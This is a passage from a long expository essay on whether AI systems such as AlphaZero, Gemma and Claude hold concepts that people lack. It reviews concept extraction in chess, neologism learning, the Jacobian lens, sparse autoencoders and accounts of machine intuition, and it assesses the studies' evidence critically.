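A vector of zeros meets every condition as stated and has the smallest possible sum, so a working version must also require a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose that minimum is 1 and the layer has three units, with activations of (4, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 5, 2) on the inferior one. The solution is then v = (⅓, 0, 0), which uses only the unit that differs most. With a single comparison, the method would therefore always find a "concept", even if the difference were accidental. Schut and colleagues compared the preferred line with several inferior ones that branch off at different moves, which makes accidental results less likely. They are still possible, because the main layer studied has 16,384 units and so offers many ways to satisfy the conditions.

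The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had labelled. For concepts about which pieces are on the board, the resulting vectors in that layer met the conditions on 99% of new examples. The figure was 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts taken from the conventional chess engine Stockfish. About ten examples were often enough for the concepts about pieces. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along the vectors for the strategic themes, it solved more puzzles on those themes. This supports the method, but the test used known themes, so the evidence that AlphaZero uses the newly found vectors is less direct.

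### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Many of the vectors would represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero could teach them to a weaker player:

1. For each vector, they collected other positions in which it also separated the preferred line from an inferior one. They called these prototypes.
2. As the student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero whose network chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It could play chess but presumably lacked the concept.
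3. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to give each move the same probability as the final version did.
4. They measured how often the two agreed on prototypes that the student had not trained on:

agreement = (positions where both prefer the same move) / (all test positions)

For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The researchers report that this stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

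Training a student on a concept's prototypes is a better test of the concept than judging whether its vector looks meaningful, because a pattern that fits only one position would not help the student with others. But students trained on prototypes also improved on random positions, so the prototypes may have been good general chess practice as well as examples of one concept.

The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The researchers fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and computed how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In the main layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857, although the human positions had slightly more variety as inputs (730 directions against 728). They then found the main components of each set, h₁, h₂, … for human games and a₁, a₂,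 … for AlphaZero's, and computed a score for each concept vector v:

novelty = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

Each term is the squared error that remains after rebuilding v as closely as possible from k components. A positive score means AlphaZero's components rebuild the vector better. The researchers kept only vectors whose score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%.

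This is a weak test of novelty. A vector would pass if the human components rebuilt it with an error of 0.31 and AlphaZero's with an error of 0.30, even though the human games capture it almost as well. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which gives its components an advantage. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the test compares two collections of games and does not measure what grandmasters know.

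### Four grandmasters

The researchers therefore tested whether people could learn the concepts. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, and didn't tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

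| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one of the first-phase puzzles, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it further, to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn one square. The bishop then goes back to e3. Black has gained a pawn move, but that move weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White then brings out more pieces and has the better position because Black's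 king is exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

After studying the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew about provoking pawn weaknesses. They think the queen sacrifice may be new, because players usually give up a queen for an immediate gain and here the gain is long-term. In a second puzzle on the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares White to push a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster found that plan useful but "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept at first and two of four afterwards.

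The teaching did not work for another concept, which involved valuing space on the board above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because Black seemed able to stay ahead in material. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples, since people prioritize other things, such as getting the king to safety early.

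### Other explanations for the improvement

Four players are too few to show much about how well people in general can learn such concepts. Schut and colleagues accept this and call the work a preliminary study and a proof of concept. They argue that only world-class players are likely to be close enough to the limits of human chess knowledge for the test to make sense, and that there are few such players.

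The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The published average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small to fit the other results. The players solved 11 more puzzles in total, from eight rises, three zeros and two falls. Thirteen whole-number changes with that pattern and total have a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be pure chance. Counting only the direction of change, eight of the ten nonzero changes were rises, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about 5% of the time.

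A more serious problem is that the players may have learned something general, such as to look harder for surprising moves after studying a dozen of them. Unlike the weaker networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that trained on random positions. Schut acknowledges in the thesis that the study had no baseline on a concept the players had not been taught. The researchers answer that top players already search for unusual ideas and work extensively with chess engines, so a few more examples should not change their habits much. This is plausible, especially for Kramnik, who had analysed AlphaZero's play in a paper with McGrath and colleagues. Schut adds that general learning from a superhuman engine would also be valuable. That is true, but it would not show that anyone had learned a particular concept.

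A future study could settle this fairly easily by including puzzles on untaught concepts in the last phase. If players improved as much on those as on the taught concepts, they would have learned something general.

The scores may understate how much the grandmasters learned. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else, which counted as wrong. Differences in puzzle difficulty could also have raised or lowered the scores.

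### New concepts or mixtures of old ones

Even if the players did learn the specific concepts, each concept could be an unusual mixture of things they already knew, such as piece activity, king safety and sacrifice. Schut and colleagues partly accept this. They define "superhuman knowledge" to include both knowledge that people do not possess and new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, so a mixture can qualify. They also argue that a concept closely related to general ideas like sacrifice can still be new because it applies them to particular arrangements of pieces, with their own considerations. Like Hewitt and colleagues, they point out that describing any concept in ordinary words will make it sound familiar.

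The second argument is the strongest. A mixture adds no expressive power, but it can be new to people. Chess players can define a "fork" in simpler terms, as a move that attacks two pieces at once, and they still benefit from having the concept. The argument about words is less helpful because it could be used to defend any claim of novelty. If every description must sound familiar, no description could show that a concept is old.

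For a mixture to be a concept, its parts also have to belong together. The two puzzles described above come from the same vector, but the researchers admit that what the puzzles have in common is not immediately clear. They tried to clarify this with a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to human ones that tend to be active in the same positions. The graph linked the concept in these puzzles to controlling space and recapturing pieces. But Schut reports that the full graph contains 180,609 links, 29% of all possible ones, so a single link is not very informative. The number of links also suggests that AlphaZero's concepts overlap heavily with known ones.

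The evidence that the concepts were new to the players is also indirect. They missed three quarters of the puzzles at first, but a player who understands the relevant concepts can still miss a move by miscalculating, and AlphaZero's search examines far more continuations than a person can. The players' comments are more informative. They described some moves as "something new", though this praise was for particular moves and may not apply to the general idea that connects them. Some of AlphaZero's ideas had also already reached human players. The book *Game Changer*, for example, had analysed its habit of advancing pawns at the edges of the board.

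The study therefore supports the fairly modest claim that AlphaZero's activations contain patterns which help choose good moves, which other networks can learn from examples, and which very strong players do not reliably apply. It is much less certain that each pattern is one concept. Schut's thesis reports the results of the same four players, notes that the researchers tested only 10% of their discovered concepts with people, and calls a larger study "crucial".

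### Human Go after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from many more players, although nobody extracted the concepts they might have learned. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 was an early sign that programs would play differently from people. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. After losing 3–0 to a later version in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said computers had shown that people were "completely wrong" about Go, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat that version 89–11.

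*Computers and chess masters* reviews a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of human players' individual moves was fairly stable until a free engine of this kind appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in under two years. Younger players improved much more. A comparison by Shin and colleagues suggests that this was not a coincidence. They compared players who had access to the new engines with players in the Korean Army, who did not, and found no significant improvement among the army players.

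Players can make better moves without learning new concepts, by memorising an engine's choices. There is some evidence of copying. *Hybrid social learning* describes how researchers replayed 300 years of human Go games and checked how often an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero would have made the same moves. Agreement had been rising for a long time and rose steeply after 2017. However, Shin and colleagues also found that players' moves became more novel and that greater novelty went with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* summarises their view that engines improved players' reasoning and encouraged innovation, rather than only supplying moves to copy. Both findings can hold, because a move that is new to human play may still be one that an engine recommends. For the same reason, novelty alone cannot show whether a player understood a move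 or memorised it. A better test would use positions that players had not studied with an engine, as the last phase of the grandmaster study did.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that some shifts in Go openings look less "alien" when compared with the game's longer history. It also treats the transfer of concepts to chess grandmasters as established, which is a stronger claim than a study of four players can support. The paper calls games a rare case of people adopting strategies that machines discovered. One likely reason is that games give quick and clear results, so a player can find out that an unfamiliar idea works before understanding why.

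## Whether a concept without a name can be put into words

A chess player can learn an unfamiliar idea from example positions before anyone has named it. It is harder to discover such an idea in a language model, because people learn about these models mostly through words, and no existing word would fit. Researchers can still teach the model a new word and ask it what the word means, or look for the concept directly in the model's activations.

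### Teaching a model a new word

The researchers who argued that our vocabulary is inadequate for machine concepts have since tested a way of adding to it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, start from the fact that a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Their method, neologism learning, adds a token:

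1. Freeze the model, so that none of its existing weights can change.
2. Add one new token, say "dax", and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word such as "single".
3. Collect questions with two answers each, one that shows the concept and one that the model would normally give. Add "Give me a dax answer" to each question.
4. Adjust only the new embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give the answers that show the concept.
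5. Ask the model what "dax" means. Hewitt and colleagues call its reply a self-verbalisation. The training examples contain no descriptions of the word, so the model cannot simply repeat one.
6. Put the description in the prompt in place of "dax" and measure whether the answers change in the same way. This is plug-in evaluation.

They tried this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, with seven simple concepts. They trained each word on 700 questions and tested it on 100 others. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers that the word closes:

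score = (result with the word − normal result) / (training result − normal result)

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, a score of 98%.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
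| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the words themselves, but Gemma had help writing them. It answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction. The stronger model could therefore have drawn on Gemma's writing style as well as on what Gemma said about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for frequent use of "like". Even so, the description of that word closed only 32% of the gap. Gemma had learned to follow the word but could hardly describe it, although the rule can be explained in one short sentence.

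The description for wrong answers had a different fault. It included an instruction to reply with one random word or a string of random characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, so the description scored higher than the word it was supposed to explain, but it would not teach a reader the concept of an incorrect answer. Plug-in evaluation measures one property of the answers, and many descriptions can produce that property. A stricter version would use questions on which rival descriptions lead to different answers.

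### Synonyms that only machines share

In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post, researchers describe asking Gemma for synonyms of a new word for single-sentence answers. The list included "lack", which they first took for a failure. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request reduced the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4, even though that model had no access to the new word.

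Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, which may be too strong. "Lack" means absence, so a person guessing what "a lack answer" meant might also leave most of the answer out. The researchers relied on their own sense of what "lack" suggests to people. "Unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery, is not a very strange choice either.

According to the blog post, asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone as "lack" or the new word. The new word had apparently captured a feature of the training answers that the researchers' label left out. This is a small example of what researchers searching for unnamed concepts would hope to find, although "terse" describes it fairly well.

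They also trained a word for a concept that has no everyday name. The concept is an answer that a stronger Gemini model gives a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and no new word, and 67% of the time with the new word. People can define this concept in a sentence but would probably struggle to recognise an instance. The experiment tested whether the word controlled Gemma's answers, not whether Gemma could explain it.

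Because the rest of the model stays frozen, a new word can only use what the model already represents, alone or in combination. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained tokens on definitions. A token for the Eiffel Tower activated the model's existing representation of it. A token for an invented tower in Montevideo conveyed that it was a famous tower in Uruguay, but the details were vague and the location was uncertain between Montevideo and Buenos Aires. So if a new word works precisely, the model probably already had the concept or its components.

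*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) found that new words changed a model's behaviour more effectively than a common form of retraining on the same data. When asked about a new word, the model occasionally made up others. These invented words may be apt, but they don't explain anything until someone works out what they mean.

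The larger obstacle is that neologism learning needs examples of the concept. In all these experiments people chose the concept first, but nobody can pick examples of an unknown concept by judgement. Researchers could instead pick them by activations, as Schut and colleagues did with chess positions, and train a word on texts that strongly activate some direction. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a related experiment, using sequences that look meaningless to people but can transmit a concept from one model to another of the same family. A word trained on those sequences might help explain what they carry.

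### What a model can report about its own activations

A model can describe a concept only if the concept reaches the part of its activations that it uses for reporting. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looks for that part in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which tokens a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

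A small change to the activations at a middle layer passes through the later layers and alters the score of every possible token. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes how the final activations respond to such a change. The researchers averaged it over positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying J by the weights that turn final activations into token scores gives one direction per token. Averaging across texts matters because a pattern may lead to the word "spider" in one text for reasons specific to that text, while the average captures the pattern's general tendency to lead to that word.

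When the model processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens picked out "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The lens can therefore reveal concepts that the model uses but doesn't mention.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, typically up to 25. To test whether the J-space matters for reporting a concept, they recorded the model's vectors for many concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped one part of the vector for its choice with the matching part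 for another item. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in only 5%, and in none once the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. Most of a concept's representation therefore seems to contribute little to the model's ability to name it.

A model can also use information without making it available for report. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines were roughly equal in length, it broke the new line in about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did so, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, the model answered 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65. Eleven passages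 gave similar results. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens this to the difference between planning where to go shopping, which people can describe, and adjusting their posture, which they mostly cannot. Gemma's use of "like" may have been automatic in this sense, but nobody has tested that.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but the evidence doesn't suggest that the rest is full of concepts without names. At most about 15% of sparse-autoencoder features lined up with the J-space, and the features outside it were mostly bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the variable in a loop that counts down. People can describe these features, and the model could report the length of a line when asked. A concept's position outside the J-space is therefore weak evidence that it can't be put into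 words.

The lens could still miss an unnamed concept, because it can output only tokens in the model's vocabulary. Even "prompt injection", the name for an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, comes out as two separate words. The lens may have a similar problem with numbers. Swapping countries redirected the model's answers in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words did so in none of 48 at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form that does not match the number words. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that other models represent numbers as helices, which makes the second explanation plausible.

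Two extensions of the lens go beyond single tokens. One uses a list of about 12,700 common words and can identify "photosynthesis", which the original lens showed only as a fragment. The other trains a model to generate free-form phrases, and it produced "delete keys while iterating" for a piece of faulty code. On average, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in activations, after a statistical rescaling. Both extensions still use existing words, so they would describe an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar words or phrases.

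At some positions, the lens's top words made no sense to the researchers. They do not know whether this was noise, a concept without a one-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise. Such words are therefore not enough to show that the network has an unnamed concept, because a fault in the method could also produce them.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

A sparse autoencoder does not start from words, so it could in principle find a concept that has no word. The labels are added later, often by another language model that reads the examples on which a feature is most active and summarises them in ordinary language. One feature in Gurnee and colleagues' study was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane". Its label was "numeric constraints and ranges", while the lens gave "limit" in several languages. Both descriptions are close,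 but a feature that tracked something slightly different from either would probably have received the same labels.

The features in a dictionary can also change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 items for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results than the newer type they tested. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful description of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

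The size of the dictionary also matters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from large dictionaries into small ones and found that some carried information the small ones had missed. They also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first, and found that many features of a large dictionary were combinations of features from a smaller one rather than basic units.

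An unstable feature may still be meaningful. The same position on a map can be given by its distances north and east or by its distances northeast and northwest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar in sparse autoencoders. Individual unstable features did not recur, but they lay in regions of activation space that did. In an artificial example where the researchers knew the true features, different runs recovered the right region but divided it up differently.

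Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and predicting text, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and Dasari (2026) found that six simple statistics from a single training run could predict which features would recur. The best predictor was crowding. Features with many close neighbours were more likely to recur than isolated ones.

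These results make it easier to discard artefacts, but harder to justify using stability to select new concepts. A concept that nobody has named may well be rare and unlike its neighbours, and such features are the least likely to recur. Keeping only stable features would remove a good deal of noise, but perhaps also some of the most interesting candidates. It would be safer to check whether the region around a candidate recurs, even if the candidate itself does not.

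### When activations determine the concepts

More data or better training will not always solve this problem, because different sets of concepts can explain the same activations equally well. Squires and Ravikumar treat concepts as hidden causes. In their framework, an explanation specifies how often each concept occurs and how the concepts produce activations. An extractor infers the concepts from the activations.

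Their simplest example of failure takes only a few fractions. Suppose that a unit is on for half of all inputs and off for the other half. On one explanation, a concept is present in half of the inputs and the unit detects it perfectly. On another, a concept is present in three quarters of the inputs, but the unit detects it only two thirds of the time and is never on without it. The second explanation also implies that the unit is on half the time:

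P(on) = 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

The explanations disagree about what it means when the unit is off. On the first, the concept is certainly absent. On the second, Bayes' rule gives

P(present | off) = (3/4 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 1/2

More observations of the unit cannot settle which is right. Labeling the inputs would settle it quickly, but only someone who already has the concept can do that.

Squires and Ravikumar prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. All the explanations must involve the same noise, and the noise must not make different distributions look identical. Apart from the noise, different combinations of concepts must produce different activations. The two explanations of the unit fail the first condition, because one involves missed detections and the other does not. Suppose also that the relation between concepts and activations is continuous and that every combination of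 concepts can occur. Then any two explanations that fit the data are translations of each other, meaning that each combination of concepts in one matches a single combination in the other.

A translation can still scramble the concepts. Suppose that the activations are a matrix G times the strengths of two independent concepts, and that both strengths follow the same standard bell curve. The distribution of the activations then depends only on GGᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. If R is a rotation, replacing G by GR changes the concepts but not the distribution:

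(GR)(GR)ᵀ = GRRᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ

The data therefore cannot distinguish loudness and pitch, for example, from two mixtures of them. The axes on the map present the same difficulty.

To rule out such mixtures, researchers need further assumptions. Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem shows that a translation remains possible only if it is compatible with the assumptions about how concepts occur and with those about how concepts produce activations. If the remaining translations only reorder or relabel the concepts, the activations determine the concepts. Independent component analysis, an older method that the framework covers, excludes the rotation by assuming that the hidden quantities are independent and do not follow bell curves.

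These guarantees assume unlimited data and don't establish whether a given language model meets the conditions. Researchers can check the assumptions against labelled examples when a concept is familiar, but they have no labels for an unnamed concept. They would need other evidence for the assumptions, such as showing that the same method recovers known concepts from the same layer.

### Verifying an unnamed concept

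To make a convincing case, researchers would first have to find a candidate concept without using a list of names. The candidate would also have to recur, at least as a region of activation space, when they change the random initialization and the dictionary size. Deliberately changing the candidate should alter the model's behaviour consistently across several tasks.

Researchers could then train a new word on examples chosen by the candidate's activation and ask the model to describe it. If a short description reproduces the behaviour, including on cases designed to separate it from similar concepts, the concept probably only needed translating into words. If no description works, the concept may be hard to express, or the model may be poor at describing what it does, as Gemma was with "like". To tell which, researchers would need to show that the same model can describe known concepts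 of similar difficulty. They should also let experts study the examples and attempt their own descriptions.

People would also have to learn the concept in a study with a comparison group, which the study of the four grandmasters lacked. Experts and a search of the literature would have to confirm that nobody had the concept already.

None of the studies of language models described here does all of this. The neologism experiments began with concepts that people had chosen, and the lenses' output is limited to existing words. If a concept passed every test, the people who had learned it could name it. A concept that people could not learn would be much harder to verify, because the remaining evidence would be its effects on the model and whether other models could learn it.

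## What would count as machine intuition, and what has been measured

Chess players often find good moves that they cannot explain, which most people would call intuition. In 1939, Alan Turing defined intuition as "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning" (quoted in Beccuti, 2024, *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition*).

The network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, appears to make judgements of this kind. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that the network, like AlphaZero's, gives every legal move a probability, which normally guides a search. Without the search, the network processes the position once and the program plays the most probable move. There are at least four accounts of intuition, and they differ on whether such a move is an example of it.

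### Recognition

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, held that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In experiments published in 1973, he and William Chase showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but most of this advantage disappeared when the pieces stood on random squares. The master had learned to recognise many patterns. In Simon's account, recognising a pattern also brings to mind a move worth considering.

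In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert judgement, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters largely meet these conditions, but stock pickers mostly do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is correct.

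To pass this test, a machine needs a regular task, practice with feedback and accurate quick answers on new cases. The amount of practice alone is not enough to judge intuition. D'Alessandro and Stevens's *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding* cites an estimate that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, had trained least or second-least of the eleven top players of his time. Carlsen had 18 years of practice when Vladimir Kramnik had 33, yet other players regarded Carlsen's intuition as exceptional.

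### Seeming

The philosopher George Bealer thought of an intuition as a state in which something seems true, which is different from believing it. For example, it seems that every property determines a set, the set of things that have it. But the property of not being a member of oneself determines no set, because that set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Logicians have known this for over a century, yet the general claim can still seem true to them.

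The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff also considers the experience essential to intuition. D'Alessandro and Stevens report that he describes it as "forceful or pushy", with a feeling of rightness. He does not require intuitions to be effortless, because some come only after hard work. D'Alessandro and Stevens reply that the work goes into preparing for the intuition, which then comes easily.

No output could show that a machine meets this standard, since a program can print "this seems true to me" whether or not anything seems true to it. Researchers can test a weaker, functional version: whether a system is still disposed to give an answer when its own further evaluation goes against it. D'Alessandro and Stevens similarly interpret a machine's "strong feeling" that a claim is true as a strong disposition to assert it. They think intuition might occur without any experience, which Chudnoff would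 reject.

### Mathematical insight

Mathematicians often use "intuition" to mean something more ambitious than a quick correct answer. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1900 that only logic gives certainty, but that mathematicians need intuition to choose among many possible procedures. Terence Tao describes three stages of mathematical education. Students first work with examples and loose ideas, then learn rigorous proof, and finally return to intuition in a "post-rigorous" stage, when they have enough command of the theory to correct their intuitions.

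The logician Kurt Gödel gave intuition a larger role. Beccuti reconstructs his argument against the view that mathematics is only a set of rules for manipulating symbols. On that view, consistency is the only reason to accept one set of axioms over another. But Gödel had proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the reason to accept its axioms has to come from outside the system. Gödel concluded that people either perceive the truth of the axioms directly, much as they perceive objects, or accept them because they work well in applications. He believed that people have such perception, but this argument alone does not prove it, because people might accept the axioms only for their usefulness.

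An example from Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, shows what insight can add to a proof. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. One can prove this by multiplying out:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². The algebra is correct but makes the result look like a coincidence. The other proof uses complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1, and defines the norm of such a number as a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the theorem follows. Someone who understands this can also look for other number systems with norms that multiply, one of which gives a similar result for sums of four squares.

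To count as having intuition, a machine would have to choose fruitful directions as well as correct answers. Under Tao's description, it would also have to be able to work out the details and correct its first impression.

### Making sense of a result afterwards

In Poincaré's account, intuition comes before the proof. Kish Bar-On and Friedman (2026), in *Rethinking Mathematical Intuition in the Age of AI*, argue from three case studies that AI programs make some of the work of intuition come later. When a program supplies a result, mathematicians still have to interpret it, criticise it and connect it with what they know. Kish Bar-On and Friedman therefore define mathematical intuition as a "family of practice-embedded capacities" for choosing directions, evaluating results and making them intelligible.

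Researchers could test a machine by this standard by giving it a correct but unexplained proof and asking which step matters most, whether the method would work under weaker assumptions, and how the result relates to nearby problems. Experts would have to judge the answers. The definition covers collaborations between people and machines, so it may also be impossible to attribute the intuition to one partner.

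### One chess move, four verdicts

Suppose Leela's network processes a new position once and selects a queen sacrifice that turns out to be the best move. For Simon, this is intuition if the network does about as well on other unfamiliar positions. Chess is regular, and the network has been trained on a huge number of positions with feedback from search and game results.

On Bealer's and Chudnoff's view, the move is not evidence for or against intuition in the network. The network may give the move a probability of 90%, but that output does not imply that the move seems right to the network.

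The network only partly fits the mathematicians' accounts of intuition. Its training targets come from search, so its quick judgements grew out of slow analysis, which resembles Tao's third stage. But a mathematician at that stage can go back and check the details, which the network cannot do in a single pass. One good move is also weak evidence that the network has found a fruitful general idea.

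Kish Bar-On and Friedman think naming a move could be part of a practice that includes intuition, but that somebody still has to make sense of the move. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines did this when they tried to work out why the lines were good.

The recognition account is the easiest to test because it depends only on performance and training. Its weakness is that a large collection of shortcuts would count as intuition if they worked on the positions tested.

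### Playing without search

An early measurement comes from the game of Go. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without search, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion two years earlier. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate the chess engine Stockfish, which relies on search. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) limits the claim of "grandmaster-level" play to human opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, note that the same network was rated only 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. They avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings are much higher than those from games at a physical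 board and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

DeepMind's player also needed more than one pass per move, because it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the move with the best evaluation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared this method with playing the top-ranked move directly. Their newer network for Leela has 191 million parameters and treats each square of the board as a separate input.

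| Player | Passes per move | Rating among programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Leela network, top-ranked move | 1 | 2374 | 93.5% |
| New Leela network, best resulting position | about 20 | 2466 | 97.2% |
| DeepMind's network, best resulting position | about 20 | 2299 | 94.2% |
| Older Leela network, top-ranked move | 1 | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Older Leela network, best resulting position | about 20 | 2168 | 92.5% |

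A rating difference d corresponds to an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The new network's single pass should therefore score about 61% against DeepMind's player, with under 2% of the computation. But the ratings have margins of error of about 37 points. Looking one move ahead still helped, and cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 6.5% to 2.8%.

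A single pass is less reliable when the solution is longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same network on forced checkmates, where it had to choose correctly at every turn. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Part of the decline occurs because longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong. If the right first move turns a mate in five into a typical mate in four, the network finds that move about three quarters of the time (58.0 / 77.2).

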